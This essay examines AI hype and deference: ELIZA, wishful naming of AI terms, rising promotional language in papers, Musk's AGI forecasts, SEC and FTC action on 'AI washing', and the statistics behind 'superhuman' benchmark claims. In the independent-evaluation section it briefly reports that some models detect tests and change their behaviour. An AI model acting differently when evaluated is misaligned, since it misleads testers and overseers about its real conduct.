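# Hype, Deference and the Critical Evaluation of AI Systems

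## What do hype and deference mean, and how could they weaken scrutiny?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are computer programs that do work people associate with thinking, such as answering questions, writing software or reading medical scans. The best-known ones today are chatbots and agents (programs that carry out a task over many steps). Both are built on large language models, which developers train to predict text. Nobody can tell from a model's design everything it will do well and where it will fail, so someone has to test it before it is used, and users then have to check its work. Hype and deference are two reasons people may test and check less than they should.

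Hype is a claim about a technology that goes beyond the evidence for it, whether or not the speaker believes it. It can start from a true fact, as when a model passes a medical exam and a writer concludes that it could run a hospital ward. LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, count human-sounding descriptions of AI as hype insofar as they distort or exaggerate what a system can do, and their account of misleading vocabulary does not require an intent to deceive. Underclaiming, or describing a system as weaker than the evidence shows, is the same mistake in the other direction. It also does harm, since people go without help they could have had or fail to prepare for a danger that has already arrived.

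"Hype" here describes claims about AI rather than the technology itself, which in late 2026 is strong and still improving quickly. In 2025 an AI agent finished ahead of roughly 95% of the teams in a big hacking contest, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, and in 2026 AI systems proved some of the most famous open conjectures in mathematics. Reporting these results is accurate, but it would be hype to infer from the proofs that the same system needs no supervision when it schedules a hospital's operations.

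### What a test can establish

Much of the evidence about AI systems comes from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare systems. A score of 90% means little by itself, so researchers often compare it with a human baseline, the score of a specified group of people on the same tasks.

The word "stated" matters because a comparison with "humans" depends on which humans took the test. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) looked at several well-known language benchmarks on which machines had outscored "humans", who were typically workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. If such workers scored 85% on a reading test and professional editors scored 97%, a system scoring 90% would be better than the workers but worse than the editors.

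Independent evaluation is testing by people who neither built the system nor profit from its success. Developers who test their own products choose which results to publish, and they have sales to protect. Independent evaluators do not have that motive, but they still face other problems. According to the AAP release, some models can now tell a test from real use and can change their behaviour accordingly, which is a difficulty for any tester.

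### Accepting an answer and accepting a claim

Deference means accepting something without checking it because one believes the source is more capable. With AI it takes two forms that are easily confused. A doctor defers to an answer when copying a dose from a chatbot into a prescription. A hospital manager defers to a claim about the system when buying the chatbot after reading that it "outperforms doctors", without asking which doctors and which patients.

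Hype and deference can each happen without the other. The manager may never use the program, and the doctor may never have seen the advertisement. The checks also differ, since the doctor needs a dosing table and the manager needs the details of the test behind the claim.

Automation bias, a narrower term than deference, is the tendency to follow an automated system's advice even when available evidence shows that the advice is wrong. Deference can turn out well, because a source that seems more capable often is, but automation bias is an error by definition. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news story on the international review of that name, mentions initial findings that dependence on AI tools promotes automation bias. The goal is appropriate reliance, which means following a system when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. This is harder than always or never trusting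 the system, because the user has to judge when it is right.

### From a better system to misplaced trust

The worry that hype weakens scrutiny is a causal claim with several parts. We can illustrate them with a hypothetical law office that uses a program to extract deadlines from contracts.

1. The program really improves. It used to get 10 contracts in 100 wrong, and now it gets 3 wrong.
2. The seller, who used to call it an assistant, starts to call it "superhuman". Used carefully, that word means better than a stated group of people at a stated task under stated conditions. The seller states none of these.
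3. The office expects more of the program, including on kinds of contract that nobody has tried it on.
4. The clerks skim where they used to read. The person who tests new versions for the office drops the easy cases, on the assumption that a superhuman program must have mastered them.
5. A missed deadline comes to light when the other side's lawyer writes, months after a clerk could have caught it.
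6. The office goes on trusting the program with contracts it handles badly, or else it throws the program out, along with all the work it did well.

Each link between these steps can be tested separately, and each can fail while the others hold. A seller can describe a real improvement soberly, or claim "superhuman" performance in a year without any improvement. Comparing announcements with measured scores would show how often each happens. An experimenter can test whether the word "superhuman" raises expectations by showing two groups the same program under different descriptions. Some readers discount advertising, so the later steps do not follow for them.

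Of the steps by which hype could weaken scrutiny, experiments on automation bias come closest to testing the one from high expectations to less checking. Researchers can plant errors in a program's output and count how many of them people catch. A clerk who expects a program to do well may still read every contract because her name is on the letter. She may also stop reading for reasons unrelated to hype, such as it being Friday afternoon. Less checking delays the discovery of errors only if there are errors to find and nobody finds them later in the process. Even when an error surfaces late, people may fix it quietly and trust the program as much as before.

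So evidence for one link does not show that the whole sequence occurs. If each of the five links held in four cases out of five, independently of the others, the full sequence would occur in about one case in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The links are probably not independent, since an office that believes advertisements probably also has lax checks, but a survey about expectations is still not proof of harm.

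Whether less checking does harm depends on how far checking falls compared with how far the error rate falls. If the old program got 100 of 1,000 contracts wrong and the clerks caught 80 of those, 20 slipped through. The new program gets 30 wrong. If the clerks, now more relaxed, catch only a fifth of those, 24 slip through, slightly more than before. If they catch half, 15 slip through, and the office has gained accuracy with less effort. The break-even catch rate in this example is one third. A claim that overstates the improvement is dangerous because it can lead people to cut checking by too much.

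### ELIZA

The idea that people credit computers with too much is about as old as the chatbot. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote the chatbot ELIZA in the mid-1960s. Its most famous script, DOCTOR, imitated the kind of psychotherapist who mostly rephrases the patient's remarks as questions.

Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, explained in full how his program produced its replies. It scanned a typed sentence for a keyword, cut the sentence up around it and fitted the pieces into a stock phrase. Given "I am very unhappy these days", it had to recognise only "I am" to print "How long have you been very unhappy these days?" Some keywords ranked above others. "Everybody" ranked above "I", so if a user complained that everybody laughed at them, the program asked whom in particular they were thinking of. If it found no keyword, it printed a filler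 such as "Please go on" or returned to an earlier remark.

Weizenbaum's program ELIZA seemed to understand people largely because it played a therapist. When a patient mentions a long boat ride and a psychiatrist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the question has a purpose, not that the psychiatrist is ignorant of boats. Weizenbaum pointed out that this assumption comes from the patient, as do all the knowledge and insight that go with it.

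Weizenbaum saw a danger well outside therapy. He wrote that people were increasingly making important decisions in response to computer output, and that whoever interpreted that output had to keep judging how far to believe it, much like a person typing to ELIZA. If such a small program could create an illusion of understanding, he reasoned, it could perhaps also create an illusion of sound judgment. "A certain danger lurks there," he wrote. He proposed experiments, including one in which researchers would tell people they were talking to a machine and then find out what they came to believe about it. In *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, Shrager (2024) argues that Weizenbaum built the program as a platform for studying how people interpret machines, and that the world then mistook it for a chatbot. Weizenbaum outlined such studies but never carried them out.

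The 1966 paper also describes the opposite reaction. Weizenbaum wrote that once somebody explains how a program works, the observer thinks "I could have written that" and dismisses it as a curio. That reaction was right about ELIZA, but as a general habit it leads to underclaiming, because someone can know that a language model predicts text without knowing how well it can prove a theorem.

Most people remember the account in Weizenbaum's 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*. He was startled by how quickly users became emotionally involved with DOCTOR. His secretary had watched him work on it for months and knew it was a program, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (Berry and Ciston, 2024) reproduces his conclusion that brief exposure to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". Shrager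 argues that the illusion relies on ordinary interpretation, the constant process by which people assign meaning to what they experience, rather than on a malfunction. In his view, mistakes in interpretation are common and usually easy to correct.

This evidence is thin because it comes from one witness, who did not report how many users reacted this way. Berry and Ciston wondered at first whether the women in Weizenbaum's stories were composites, though by August 2024 they were fairly sure of the secretary's name. But if the story is roughly right, it is evidence against the simplest version of the causal chain. No salesman had told the secretary that DOCTOR understood people, so sober advertising would not have prevented her reaction. She had good reason to expect little of the program, and she still treated it as something worth talking to in private.

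Other people did defer to a claim about the system. Weizenbaum recalled in an interview that psychiatrists around Cambridge became "instant converts" and urged him to develop the program for clinical use, while the group he worked with at Massachusetts General Hospital stayed cautious. One reaction that shocked him, according to the University of St Andrews' *Joseph Weizenbaum*, was the belief that ELIZA had solved the problem of getting computers to understand language. Looking at the program's rules would have corrected that belief.

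### Wishful mnemonics

In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (1976) criticized his colleagues for using what he called wishful mnemonics. A mnemonic, in programming, is a name that reminds the programmer what a piece of code is for. Such names are harmless in ordinary software, because whoever names a routine "sort" already knows how to sort. But nobody knew how to make a computer understand anything, so a researcher who called the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" was assuming what the program was supposed to demonstrate. McDermott wrote that such a researcher "may mislead a lot of people, most prominently himself".

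He proposed calling the loop "G0034" and seeing whether one could still convince anybody that it did some part of understanding. He applied the same test to programs that stored the fact that happiness is a state of mind by linking two labels, HAPPINESS and STATE-OF-MIND. Read the Sequences' *Truly Part of You* recounts how the programmer can change the second label to G1073 and see whether he still admires his system. The test is also fair to good programs, because one that does something remarkable still does it under the name G0034.

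McDermott also thought that a wishful name could hurt the people who chose it. He suggested that researchers might have kept their government funding if they had called "mechanical translation" by a humbler name, "word-by-word text manipulation". His example illustrates the last step of the chain, lost trust.

Mitchell applied the same complaint to benchmarks. Researchers had named tests after broad abilities, as in the "General Language Understanding Evaluation", and when machines scored above the human baseline, journalists reported that computers were getting better than humans at reading. The tests covered only narrow versions of those abilities, and many let a machine score well by exploiting statistical shortcuts. Mitchell was writing in 2021 about much weaker systems than today's, and her estimate of what machines cannot do is out of date. Her point about names still holds, because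 a reader who sees only a test's name cannot tell how much of the ability it covers.

Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind writing in a personal capacity, has applied McDermott's argument to current AI vocabulary. His essay *Dreams of AI alignment*, online by February 2024, lists "attention", "learning", "agent" and "reward" among the suspect terms. In reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and error, "reward" is a number that the training process uses to adjust the system, but the word suggests something the system wants. A later version of the essay adds "reasoning" models, the industry's name for language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer.

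LaCroix and colleagues trace how the word "reasoning" spread. The paper that popularised the intermediate steps, under the name "chain of thought", left open whether the network was "actually 'reasoning'", yet its title says that the method "Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models". Whether the steps improve a model's answers is a separate question, which researchers can settle with a test that doesn't depend on calling the steps reasoning.

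Turner grants that some of these terms are useful, but suggests replacing them at least in one's private thoughts. Several readers of the original essay thought he was criticizing the wrong thing. One wrote that by "expectation" he meant a weighted average over a probability distribution, and that critics should examine arguments and object to the language only when somebody draws a false conclusion from it. For a specialist like that, a strong word may well not inflate expectations. Turner answered that he had talked with people who used the words and found mistakes in their reasoning that mirrored the words' connotations, and that he had probably lost about 3,000 hours of his own life to such confusions. This is one researcher's testimony, unsupported by measurement. Another reader reported coping by flagging the loose term and keeping both meanings in mind until one of them caused trouble,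 but admitted to being basically unable to do this when tired.

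## How do gains in capability turn into inflated claims?

A specialist who writes "reasoning" can keep a narrow meaning in mind, but someone who reads the word in a headline does not know that meaning. A result usually passes through several people before it reaches the headline, each with less space to describe it than the last, and they tend to cut the words that limited the claim.

### From the abstract to the podium

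The AI laboratory DeepMind built a family of programs, best known as AlphaZero, that learned Go and later chess by playing against themselves. In *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, Thais (2024) points out that the researchers' 2017 paper described the Go program as "superhuman" and as working "without human knowledge". She objects that people who understood Go had built it. Both phrases are defensible in a narrow sense, since the program played better than the best humans and learned without records of human games, although its makers gave it the rules. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, then compared the system to a chess-playing alien. LaCroix and colleagues quote a later New York Times article that called AlphaZero "humankind's first glimpse of an awesome new kind of intelligence". The result was a major one, and nobody needed to lie for the claims to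 grow. But the researchers were describing play at a board game with fixed rules, and the phrase in the Times doesn't mention the game.

Authors drop conditions and open questions when they write a title or an abstract, as happened with the "elicits reasoning" paper, and this gains them the attention of reviewers and readers. A company's press office drops the comparison group and the failures because it has something to sell. Thais cites surveys in which AI researchers often took a system's predictions at face value, so the press office may have no margin of error to leave out. She also recalls that the Chinese company Baidu cheated on ImageNet, a benchmark for recognising objects in photographs, to get better numbers for its marketing.

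A headline writer then leaves out the specific task, so a program that spots one kind of fracture better than six radiologists is described as a program that beats doctors, and the outlet gets more readers. LaCroix and colleagues concede that journalists may be justified in adopting a word that researchers already use in their papers. Investors profit if the stronger claim brings in more buyers.

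A gain in capability gives politicians and officials something to announce, and they tend to describe a prototype as if it were a finished product. In 1958 the New York Times reported that the US Navy had revealed the "embryo" of a computer that it expected to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. The device was the perceptron, an early learning machine that had just managed to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. Official vocabulary has grown bolder since then, and in September 2026 US federal agencies were ordered to call AI "Super Intelligence".

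Examples like these are easy to collect, but they do not show how often people inflate results. Measuring that would require following a random sample of results, including those reported soberly, from the paper to the speech. Researchers have better numbers for the first step, when authors write their own abstracts.

### Counting strong words

Rangarajan and Krishnan (2026), in *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act*, measured promotional language in abstracts from NeurIPS, one of the main AI research conferences. They used word lists from an earlier study of grant applications, which sorted promotional language into categories such as importance, novelty, rigour and scale, and counted the words with software. The average rate per abstract rose from 1.10 per 100 words in 2015 to 1.69 in 2024. In a 200-word abstract, that is an increase from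 about two promotional words to a little more than three.

An increase at one conference could reflect a change in how all scientists write. So Rangarajan and Krishnan ran the same count on three other collections: machine-learning papers on the preprint server arXiv, arXiv papers from other fields, and biomedical abstracts in the PubMed database. The rate in the other arXiv fields rose more slowly. The gap widened after late 2022, when AI writing assistants became widely available, and they suspect that the assistants amplify hype. The timing is consistent with this, but AI research also attracted a lot of money and newcomers in those years, which could have had the same effect on people writing without assistants.

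In *Shifting norms in scholarly publications*, Cunningham, Smyth and Smyth (2025) counted uses of 139 hype terms, such as "novel", "robust", "unique" and "first", in 17 million papers published from 2000 to 2024 in 23 fields. Use of the terms grew in every field. Business papers had the highest rate for most of the period, but computer science now ranks first. They repeated the analysis with other researchers' word lists and got very similar results, so the trend does not depend on one choice of words.

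They also tried to separate papers by likely use of AI. They collected 300 words that language models use far more often than people do, such as "delve", and compared the quarter of recent abstracts richest in these words with the quarter poorest in them. In all four scientific fields they examined this way, the first group contained about 30% more hype, a small to medium difference by the usual statistical standards. Part of the difference may come from the method itself, because some of the 300 words, such as "groundbreaking", are promotional.

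Rangarajan and Krishnan write that their categories capture language that goes beyond the evidence. A word count cannot establish this because it does not compare the language with the evidence. "First" is accurate if nobody had done the work before. "Significant", "robust" and "efficient" have technical meanings that a word count cannot distinguish from praise. AI systems also improved enormously between 2015 and 2024, so some of the stronger words may describe stronger results. And a false claim such as "the program makes no errors" would score zero because it contains none of the listed words.

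Researchers seem to have a reason to promote their work. *Examining the Cognitive Gap Between Authors and Peer Reviewers* (Yang and Zhang, 2026) compared the introductions of 15,328 Nature Communications papers with their reviewers' comments, and estimated each paper's novelty from its reference list. Among highly novel papers, those with stronger promotional language got more favourable assessments. Among moderately novel papers, stronger language went with more disagreement between reviewers, and among the least novel it made little difference to disagreement. The journal had accepted all these papers, so the comparison cannot show whether promotion gets weak work published. It does suggest that researchers who describe a real advance too modestly, perhaps for fear of hype, get less favourable assessments.

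### Comparing a claim with its evidence

Readers can tell whether a sentence is exaggerated only by comparing it with the results it describes. *RIGOURATE* (James, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that makes this comparison within a single paper. The system takes a claim from the abstract or introduction, searches the rest of the paper for relevant passages, tables and figures, and scores the claim from 0 (the wording fits the evidence) to 1 (clearly overstated), with a short explanation.

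To create training examples, James and colleagues had eight language models rate 10,641 claims from 872 papers submitted to NeurIPS and another leading conference, ICLR. The models rated each claim from the paper alone and then again after reading the peer reviews, which made the ratings slightly harsher on average. The team then trained smaller models to predict the ratings.

A test on one of Xiao's own earlier papers gives a feel for the scores. The paper concerns embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a language model represents sentences, and its experiments had found that these drift towards the centre of their mathematical space during training. The team kept the evidence fixed and changed only the wording:

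| Wording of the claim | Score |
|---|---|
| "We formally prove" that the embeddings converge at the centre | 0.85 |
| The movement is "consistent" and "clarifies" poorly covered regions | 0.6 |
| "We find" that the embeddings move towards the centre | 0.2 |
| Observations "suggest" that this movement is one of several dynamics | 0.1 |

The highest score is easy to justify because the paper contained experiments and no proof. A word list might well have missed the inflated claim, since "prove" is an ordinary word in mathematics.

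The human check on the ratings was small. Two evaluators with doctoral-level training each rated 30 claims, and their agreement with the automatic scores was 0.62, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The method also has limits that more training would not remove. It compares a claim with the evidence in the same paper, so a false claim can get an excellent score if the experiment was flawed, for example because the test questions had leaked into the system's training data. It also measures only overstatement. An author who had a formal proof but wrote "our observations suggest" would presumably score close to 0, as if the wording matched the evidence. James and colleagues want a high score to prompt a closer look by a person, and they warn against rejecting papers because of it.

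### Words with two meanings

Neither method explains why strong language works on readers. LaCroix and colleagues attribute this to strategic polysemy, the use of a word with two related meanings, a modest technical one and a grand everyday one. They call the practice "glosslighting", from "glossary" and "gaslighting". The audience hears the grand sense, and a speaker who is challenged can retreat to the modest one. A researcher can do this while sincerely meaning the technical sense, and the employer still benefits from the everyday one.

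Their best example is the word "agent". In computer science, it has long meant a program that turns inputs into actions. They describe an "agentic" product as a loop in which the language model generates text, other software reads it and calls a tool such as a web search, and the result goes back to the model, until some stopping condition is met. In everyday speech, an agent has intentions and can be blamed. Google defines AI agents as having "reasoning, planning, and memory" and some autonomy to make decisions. Soon after Google promoted its agents at its 2025 developer conference, headlines such as "Who's to Blame When AI Agents Screw Up?" appeared.

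The example supports half of the theory, because it shows the everyday sense spreading from a company's text to the news. It does not show a retreat, because Google put the ambitious meaning on record and LaCroix and colleagues quote no later occasion when the company fell back on the modest one. They have better evidence of retreat from research papers. In a footnote, one team kept the words "thought", "metacognition" and "deception" for language models but denied implying consciousness or human-like mechanisms. Even that could be ordinary scientific care. An experiment could settle how the word "agent" affects readers. Researchers could show one group a product description containing "agent" and another group the same description with "program that calls a language model repeatedly" instead, then ask both what they would trust the product to do unsupervised.

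LaCroix and colleagues also go too far in the other direction when they present agentic AI as largely a new label on old architectures, with minimal extra engineering. They repeat the "I could have written that" reaction and overlook how well such a loop did in the 2025 hacking contest.

### Promises about the distant future

Some of the boldest claims concern systems that do not exist yet, so defining today's terms would not help to check them. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, coined the term "deep hype" for promises to transform civilisation at some unclear future time. Hype about a gadget lasts until people buy it, but deep hype can attract money and political attention for years because almost nobody can check it now.

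Belsunces Gonçalves uses the example of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a contested term for AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has made AGI its mission. It announced a $10 billion partnership with Microsoft in January 2023 and a funding round of up to $40 billion in April 2025. President Trump endorsed Stargate, a $500 billion infrastructure project that its backers justified by the need to stay ahead in an AI race. Predicted dates have varied. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, said in 2011 that there was a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. In autumn 2024, Sam Altman of OpenAI spoke of superintelligence in "a few thousand days", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that it could come as early as 2026 or much later. Demis Hassabis, another co-founder of DeepMind, said in 2025 that AGI would begin to arrive in 2030. Belsunces Gonçalves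 believes that such dates often reflect funding cycles and competition.

The dates alone do not show that. They come from four people who may mean different things by AGI, and differences between their forecasts do not show that any one of them has pushed back a deadline. Legg's forecast is for 2028, so it can be checked then. Connecting forecasts with money would require comparing each person's statements over the years with their company's funding rounds. Belsunces Gonçalves's paper is theoretical and does not make this comparison. Investors also had an existing product to fund. He grants that the visible progress of ChatGPT and similar systems makes talk of AGI more credible, but a sceptic of his theory would say that this progress was the main reason to invest. Some of the grand promises have also begun to come true. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that AGI could help to discover new scientific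 knowledge, and three years later AI systems were proving famous conjectures, whether or not one calls them AGI.

His theory better fits promises that have neither a definition nor a date. Altman told one interviewer that after AGI "the world mostly goes on in mostly the same way", with faster growth, and wrote elsewhere that the price of many goods would "eventually fall dramatically". Almost any future would fit one of these two statements. Such a promise can bring in money today, and no later event will clearly count against the person who made it.

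### Elon Musk's forecasts

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX and sells the chatbot Grok, has put dates on his predictions about AI. In an interview in April 2024, he guessed that there would be AI "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year", meaning 2025. On August 31, 2026, he posted that AI would be able to do "anything digital", by which he meant work that does not require "shaping atoms", "at a superhuman level by the end of next year", meaning 2027. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Gary Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of AI companies, compares the two forecasts and judges that the first failed and that Musk has essentially just postponed the date by two years.

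He is right about the first forecast on any ordinary reading. At the end of 2025, no AI outdid the most capable person in every area. The second forecast still has a year to run, so nobody can call it wrong yet. It is narrower than the first because it leaves out physical work, but it covers all digital work. Musk also dropped his hedges. In 2024 he said "my guess" and "probably", but in 2026, after one missed deadline, he wrote that AI "will" do it. In neither forecast does he specify which humans he means or how to measure the result, so a supporter could declare victory when AI beats the average office worker at most tasks, while a critic could hold out until it beats the best specialist at every one.

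News outlets changed the forecasts further. In 2024 Musk had added that "the total amount of sort of sentient compute of AI" would probably exceed all humans in five years. The statement is vague but seems to be about a total quantity of computing. Fortune (2024) dropped the "probably" and paraphrased it as a forecast that AI would be smarter than every human on earth within five years. But the magazine also warned that Musk's forecasts are often premature, especially for products he is trying to sell, and mentioned his promises about self-driving Teslas and about flying to Mars by 2024. The Indian newspaper Free Press Journal weakened the claim in the 2026 post but also added to it. It reported that AI would "match or exceed" people in nearly every category of digital work, then listed fields that Musk had supposedly named, from legal work to accounting. The post that Marcus reproduces names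 no fields, and the newspaper took the list from an unidentified summary circulating on X, Musk's social network.

"Deep hype" describes this case imperfectly, because people could check the 2024 forecast after 20 months, and Marcus did. Yet Musk seems to have suffered little for being wrong, and the 2026 post drew about 1.5 million views within days. So a forecast that people can check can still work as hype if the forecaster loses nothing when it fails. The failed forecast is also weak evidence about AI itself, which improved greatly between the two statements, so a 2024 forecast of little change would have been wrong too.

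### What restrains exaggeration

A bet makes a forecaster pay for being wrong. *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022) challenged Musk over an earlier forecast. Marcus offered him $1 million against the 2024 forecast and again against the 2026 forecast, and by Marcus's account Musk did not respond either time. Marcus reported at the time, in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*, that an investor had offered to raise the 2024 stake to $10 million. Musk's silence proves little about what he believes, since he is too rich to need the money. But a bet also requires both sides to write down what would count as winning, which would be useful even with no money at stake.

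Peer reviewers can demand that authors tone down a claim, if the reviewers have time. Rangarajan and Krishnan want NeurIPS to try seven writing standards in 2027, including a plain-language summary and a rule that every citation must support a specific claim. None of the standards limits sensational words, but the free checking software Rangarajan and Krishnan propose would show authors and reviewers how many a paper contains.

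The law provides a stronger deterrent, at least in principle, to "AI washing", which means making false claims about AI to attract investors or customers. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what US companies tell investors, announced settlements with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, over misleading statements about their use of AI. They paid a combined $400,000. Later that year the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, acted against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer". According to the commission, DoNotPay had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer. The complaint relied on the company's lack of evidence for claiming that it did, and did not depend on showing that the chatbot was bad.

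In 2026 the SEC gave signs of closer attention. Nicodemus (2026), in *By creating a new AI and exams position*, reported in July that a new post at the agency might signal stricter enforcement of its Marketing Rule, which governs advertising by investment advisers. In October David Woodcock, the SEC's head of enforcement, told Reuters that the agency was reviewing what AI companies disclose to investors (EconoTimes, *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action*, 2026). According to Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures*, his lawyers are looking for companies that fail to disclose their use of AI properly and for fraudsters who use AI to deceive people on social media. PYMNTS's *SEC’s AI Disclosure Scrutiny Meets Growing Unease Over Infrastructure Financing* (2026) links the review to worries about how AI companies pay for their data centres.

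Enforcement signals are different from actual cases, however. The SEC (2026) filed 348 enforcement actions of all kinds in the fiscal year that ended in September. WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) describes that as a continued decline but warns clients not to mistake lower numbers for lower risk. The total includes insider trading, market manipulation and much else, so it is weak evidence about AI washing. Two-thirds of the agency's standalone actions included charges against at least one individual, which might worry a founder who is tempted to exaggerate.

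Much of the hype would survive even vigorous enforcement. An investigator can examine a product to check whether it uses AI, and a regulator can fine a fund this year for falsely claiming to pick its shares with AI. Forecasts are harder to police. The claim that AI will do all digital work better than people by the end of 2027 can't be proved false before 2028, and US securities law gives public companies considerable protection for forward-looking statements that come with proper warnings.

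## What evidence would justify calling a system "superhuman"?

Nobody can check a forecast for 2027 until the year is over, but others can test a claim that an existing system is superhuman once the speaker states the task, the people compared, the conditions, and the range of inputs over which the advantage holds. For example, a company that advertises a phone app as superhuman at identifying birds would have to say whom it compared the app with, under what conditions, and on which birds.

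The task is probably to name the species in a photograph, which is only part of birdwatching. A birdwatcher also has to notice the bird and often recognises it by its song. The people compared with the app could be schoolchildren, members of a local club or the ornithologists who write field guides. The app could have beaten their average, the best of them, or the answer they agreed on after discussion.

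The conditions are the time, tools, information and incentives on each side. A club member with five seconds and no book will do worse than one with an evening and a shelf of field guides. One who knows that the photograph was taken in Norway in January can rule out most of the world's birds, and one who earns a few cents per answer may not try very hard. The range of inputs matters too, because the app might do better than club members on sharp pictures of adult European birds but worse on chicks or birds half hidden by leaves.

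An app that beats birdwatching club members at naming adult European birds from sharp photographs, at five seconds per picture, is a good app and can accurately be called superhuman at that task. But buyers who see only the word "superhuman" have to guess the task, the conditions and who the app was compared with, and they may well assume it beat ornithologists.

Even researchers often leave out the conditions under which people were tested. *HumanVQA* (2026) includes an audit of 101 reports on benchmarks that combine images and text. Only 49 gave a human baseline, and of those, one stated a time limit for the people taking the test and one stated the resolution of their screens. A person reading small print in a picture will do much worse on a phone than on a large monitor, so readers of nearly all these reports cannot tell whether a model outscored people because it was better at the task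 or because their screens made the test harder.

### A two-point lead

Suppose a model answers 91 of 100 questions correctly and the human baseline is 89. A different hundred questions would have produced slightly different scores, so we need to know how much of the model's two-point lead could be luck.

For a score *p* on *n* questions, the variance (a measure of this luck) is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. Adding the variances of the two scores and taking the square root gives the standard error of the difference:

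√(0.91 × 0.09/100 + 0.89 × 0.11/100) ≈ 0.042

The usual 95% margin is about twice the standard error, or 8 points. The model leads by 2 points, so it could be anywhere from 6 points worse to 10 points better. Shrinking the margin to 2 points would take about 1,700 questions on each side.

This calculation treats the two samples as independent, as if the people and the model had answered different questions. If they answered the same ones, it is better to look only at the questions that exactly one side got right. If there were two such questions, a model only as good as the people would get both of them one time in four. A lead of ten such questions to eight would be no stronger evidence that the model is better.

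Whether the model counts as superhuman also depends on which people it was compared with. If the human score of 89 came from online workers, and specialists score 97 on a test of the same size, the model trails the specialists by 6 points. The margin of error is about 6.5 points, so the specialists are probably better than the model, but not certainly.

Mistakes in the answer key can change which side wins. Suppose a model scores 91 on a 100-question test and people score 89, but the official answers to four of the questions are wrong. If the people answered those four correctly and the model, whose training data contained similar mistakes, gave the official answers, the corrected scores are 93 for the people and 87 for the model. If instead the model was right on all four and the people gave the official answers, the model has 95 and the people have 85. When scores are this close, somebody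 has to read the questions on which the two sides disagreed before anyone uses the word "superhuman".

### SuperGLUE and SQuAD

Some of the best-known benchmarks had all these problems. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues (2023) examined how researchers had measured human performance on two tests of natural language understanding (NLU). SuperGLUE combined ten language tasks, and SQuAD consisted of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. Machines had beaten the human baseline on six of the ten SuperGLUE tasks and on both versions of SQuAD, and many people had concluded that the tasks were solved.

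On almost all SuperGLUE tasks, the systems answered the full test set and people answered only a sample. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, people answered 100 questions, or 3% of the total. They scored 89.0, and the best of the five leading systems scored 92.4. By the formula above, the sampling error in the human score alone is about 6 points either way, so the system's 3.4-point lead was well within the margin of error.

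The human scores were also calculated in different ways. For most tasks, researchers took the majority answer of several workers. For WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, they averaged individual scores. The choice matters because a majority can be more accurate than its members. If five people each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 94% of the time. A machine that scores 90% would do better than each person but worse than the majority. In the first version of SQuAD, researchers picked one worker's answer and marked it against the others' answers. Tedeschi and colleagues think this probably made people look worse than they were.

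The workers had little reason to do their best. Pay ranged from $3.60 an hour for one SuperGLUE task to $23.75 for others, and nobody reported the rate for another task. The SQuAD workers were advised to finish five questions in two minutes. Nobody tested how much better they would have done with more time and money.

Some of the answer keys were wrong. One passage described shower gel as an "effective and perfectly acceptable substitute to shampoo", but the official answer to whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel was yes. On another question, about what affects the motion of a moving object, "Mass of the object" was marked correct and "The object's mass" incorrect. A careful reader loses points on such questions, while a machine may have picked up patterns in the data that lead it to the official answer.

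High scores could also depend on a narrow range of inputs. The language model BART answered 76% of one set of questions correctly, but less than 2% of questions when neither the question nor its answer was in the training data.

Tedeschi and colleagues concluded in 2023 that there was no real evidence that the language models of the time were superhuman. They also said they could not claim the opposite, since nobody had compared models with people under fair conditions. ChatGPT then scored 58 on a SuperGLUE task on which people scored 100. Models have improved so much since then that the paper is now mainly useful as a history of how researchers built human baselines.

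It asked benchmark makers to train their human participants, pay them properly and publish each person's answers, so that others could recalculate the baseline differently. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI tests in chemistry and biology, turned similar advice into a checklist for developers. A report with a human baseline should state how many people took part, what qualifications they had, how the researchers recruited them, what resources they could use, and how their test differed from the model's. Developers without one should explain why a human baseline was not appropriate or feasible.

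A developer could follow all this advice and still know little about inputs that the benchmark leaves out.

### A superhuman program that amateurs can outwit

Some machines are clearly superhuman. A pocket calculator multiplies eight-digit numbers faster and more reliably than any person with a pencil, whatever the numbers, so it meets all four conditions. For the mathematical conjectures that AI systems proved in 2026, the human baseline is every mathematician who had tried and failed to prove them. That is a very strong baseline, but we can't infer a system's success rate on other conjectures from one proof.

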